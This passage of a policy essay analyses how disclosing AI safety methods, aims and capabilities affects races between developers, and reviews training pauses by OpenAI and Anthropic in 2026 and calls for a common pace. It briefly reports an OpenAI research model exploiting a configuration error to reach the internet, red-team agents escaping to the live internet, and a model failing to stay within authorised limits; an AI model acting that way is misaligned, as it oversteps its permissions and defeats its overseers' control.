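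*The IAEA Solution* analyses another option, a deal in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both countries keep the deal because they gain from it. But when the prize for being first is large, the deal works only for some sizes of the gap between them. The leader must also keep its discoveries secret from anyone who hasn't agreed to the deal, which full publication would rule out.

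### What each kind of disclosure does to rivals

Bostrom thinks sharing safety methods is clearly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Sharing them makes precautions easier for every developer, including careless ones. Outsiders may also contribute more to safety than to capabilities, because it is easier for a company to fool itself about whether its model is safe than about whether it works.

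OpenAI made this kind of disclosure in August. It described how it monitors its agents and estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run them. Another company could copy the system or budget for the extra computing power, but it would learn little about how to train a stronger model. Deciding what to disclose is harder when a method makes a model both safer and more capable.

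Statements of aims have a smaller effect. A believable promise to share the benefits could reduce hostility, but a target with a deadline could increase it. If a rival reads that OpenAI wants an automated researcher by March 2028, it may decide that it needs one by 2027. Companies could publish what they intend to do with their AI without giving a schedule, though outsiders would then have less to hold them to.

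Judging by the models, disclosing capabilities can help when rivals are far apart or want to check that everyone is keeping to an agreed pace, but it is most dangerous when two hostile rivals are nearly level and neither can react to the other in time. A company can reduce the danger by reporting that an AI model has passed a threshold without saying by how much.

Disclosing training methods helps rivals most directly. Bostrom writes that if several companies build on the same code, their systems may all have the same flaw, so having many AI developers would give less protection than it seems to. The case for secrecy is strongest for methods a company discovers shortly before building a system it doesn't yet know how to control.

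A law could require companies to publish their safety methods and evidence of risk while letting them keep their training methods secret. This would avoid most of the harm Bostrom fears, but it would leave companies with the incentive the AI Futures Project wants to remove.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers slowed some of their work in 2026, which provides a limited test of these arguments. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The main reasons OpenAI gave were the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. It said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

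The pause was only partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's figures show that its researchers moved most of the restricted Astra work to other models.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, some escaped to the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably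 stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It later delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

These decisions show that competition does not always make pausing impossible. Two leading companies stopped valuable work while their rivals were close behind. OpenAI also accepted lower performance for the sake of safety when it put expensive monitoring on its agents.

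But Bostrom worried about much longer delays. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If a leader is 90 days ahead, 25 days uses up 28% of its lead, and less if the pause is partial. The six-month delay in Bostrom's example would be twice as long as the lead. Companies that are willing to pause for weeks may therefore still be unable to pause for half a year.

It is harder to tell how rivals responded. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training. Both companies must have done most of the work on these models earlier, so the release dates don't show whether either sped up because OpenAI had slowed down.

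### Calls for a common pace

In September, Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate. Fudenberg and Koh record that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on technology for controlling how fast frontier AI advances. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

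Gan helps explain why a chief executive might ask for a common rule instead of slowing down alone. In his model, when one laboratory adopts the slower pace by itself, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule that bound every laboratory. But a company that wanted protection from new competitors might make the same request, so the request is weak evidence of a chief executive's motives. Delaying a training run is better evidence of sincerity because the company has to give something up.

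The US government declined to set a slower pace. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, and the White House Accord doesn't limit how fast the companies that signed it develop AI. Its audits could still reduce risk, but in Gan's model, even requiring every laboratory to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%. A common pace would lower it to 4%. Those figures depend on his assumptions, but they show why audits and a limit on speed aren't substitutes for each other.

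### What these events can show about cause

Companies slowed down after their models broke into other people's systems or escaped their own. None of them said a rival's disclosure was the reason. These events are therefore better evidence that visible accidents slow companies down than that openness does. Publicity may have contributed, but OpenAI might have paused even if nobody outside the company had known about the attack on Hugging Face.

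OpenAI's statements about rivals also fit more than one explanation. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Pachocki described "an incredible feeling of urgency", partly because he expected the same kind of development to happen outside OpenAI. Someone who expects that could want to finish the safety work quickly so that others can copy it, or to finish the next model before rivals finish theirs.

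The AI Futures Project's proposal went untested in 2026 because no group of leading companies agreed to publish all their methods. Developers of open-weight models share a lot and still compete hard, but their closed rivals can use what they publish without sharing anything in return. This fits Bostrom's worry about developers who aren't bound by an agreement to publish, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if all developers were.

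Even a clear link between secrecy and racing would be hard to interpret, because each can cause the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy. When OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4, it cited competition as one reason. If companies became more open and slowed down in the same year, openness might have eased the race, or an accident might have both eased the race and made it easier for companies to be open.

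Weekly figures on each company's computing power would help show how developers respond when a competitor slows down. OpenAI published some for the week after it restricted work on Astra. If its rivals published theirs for the same period, outsiders could see whether they moved chips into training, slowed down too, or carried on as before.
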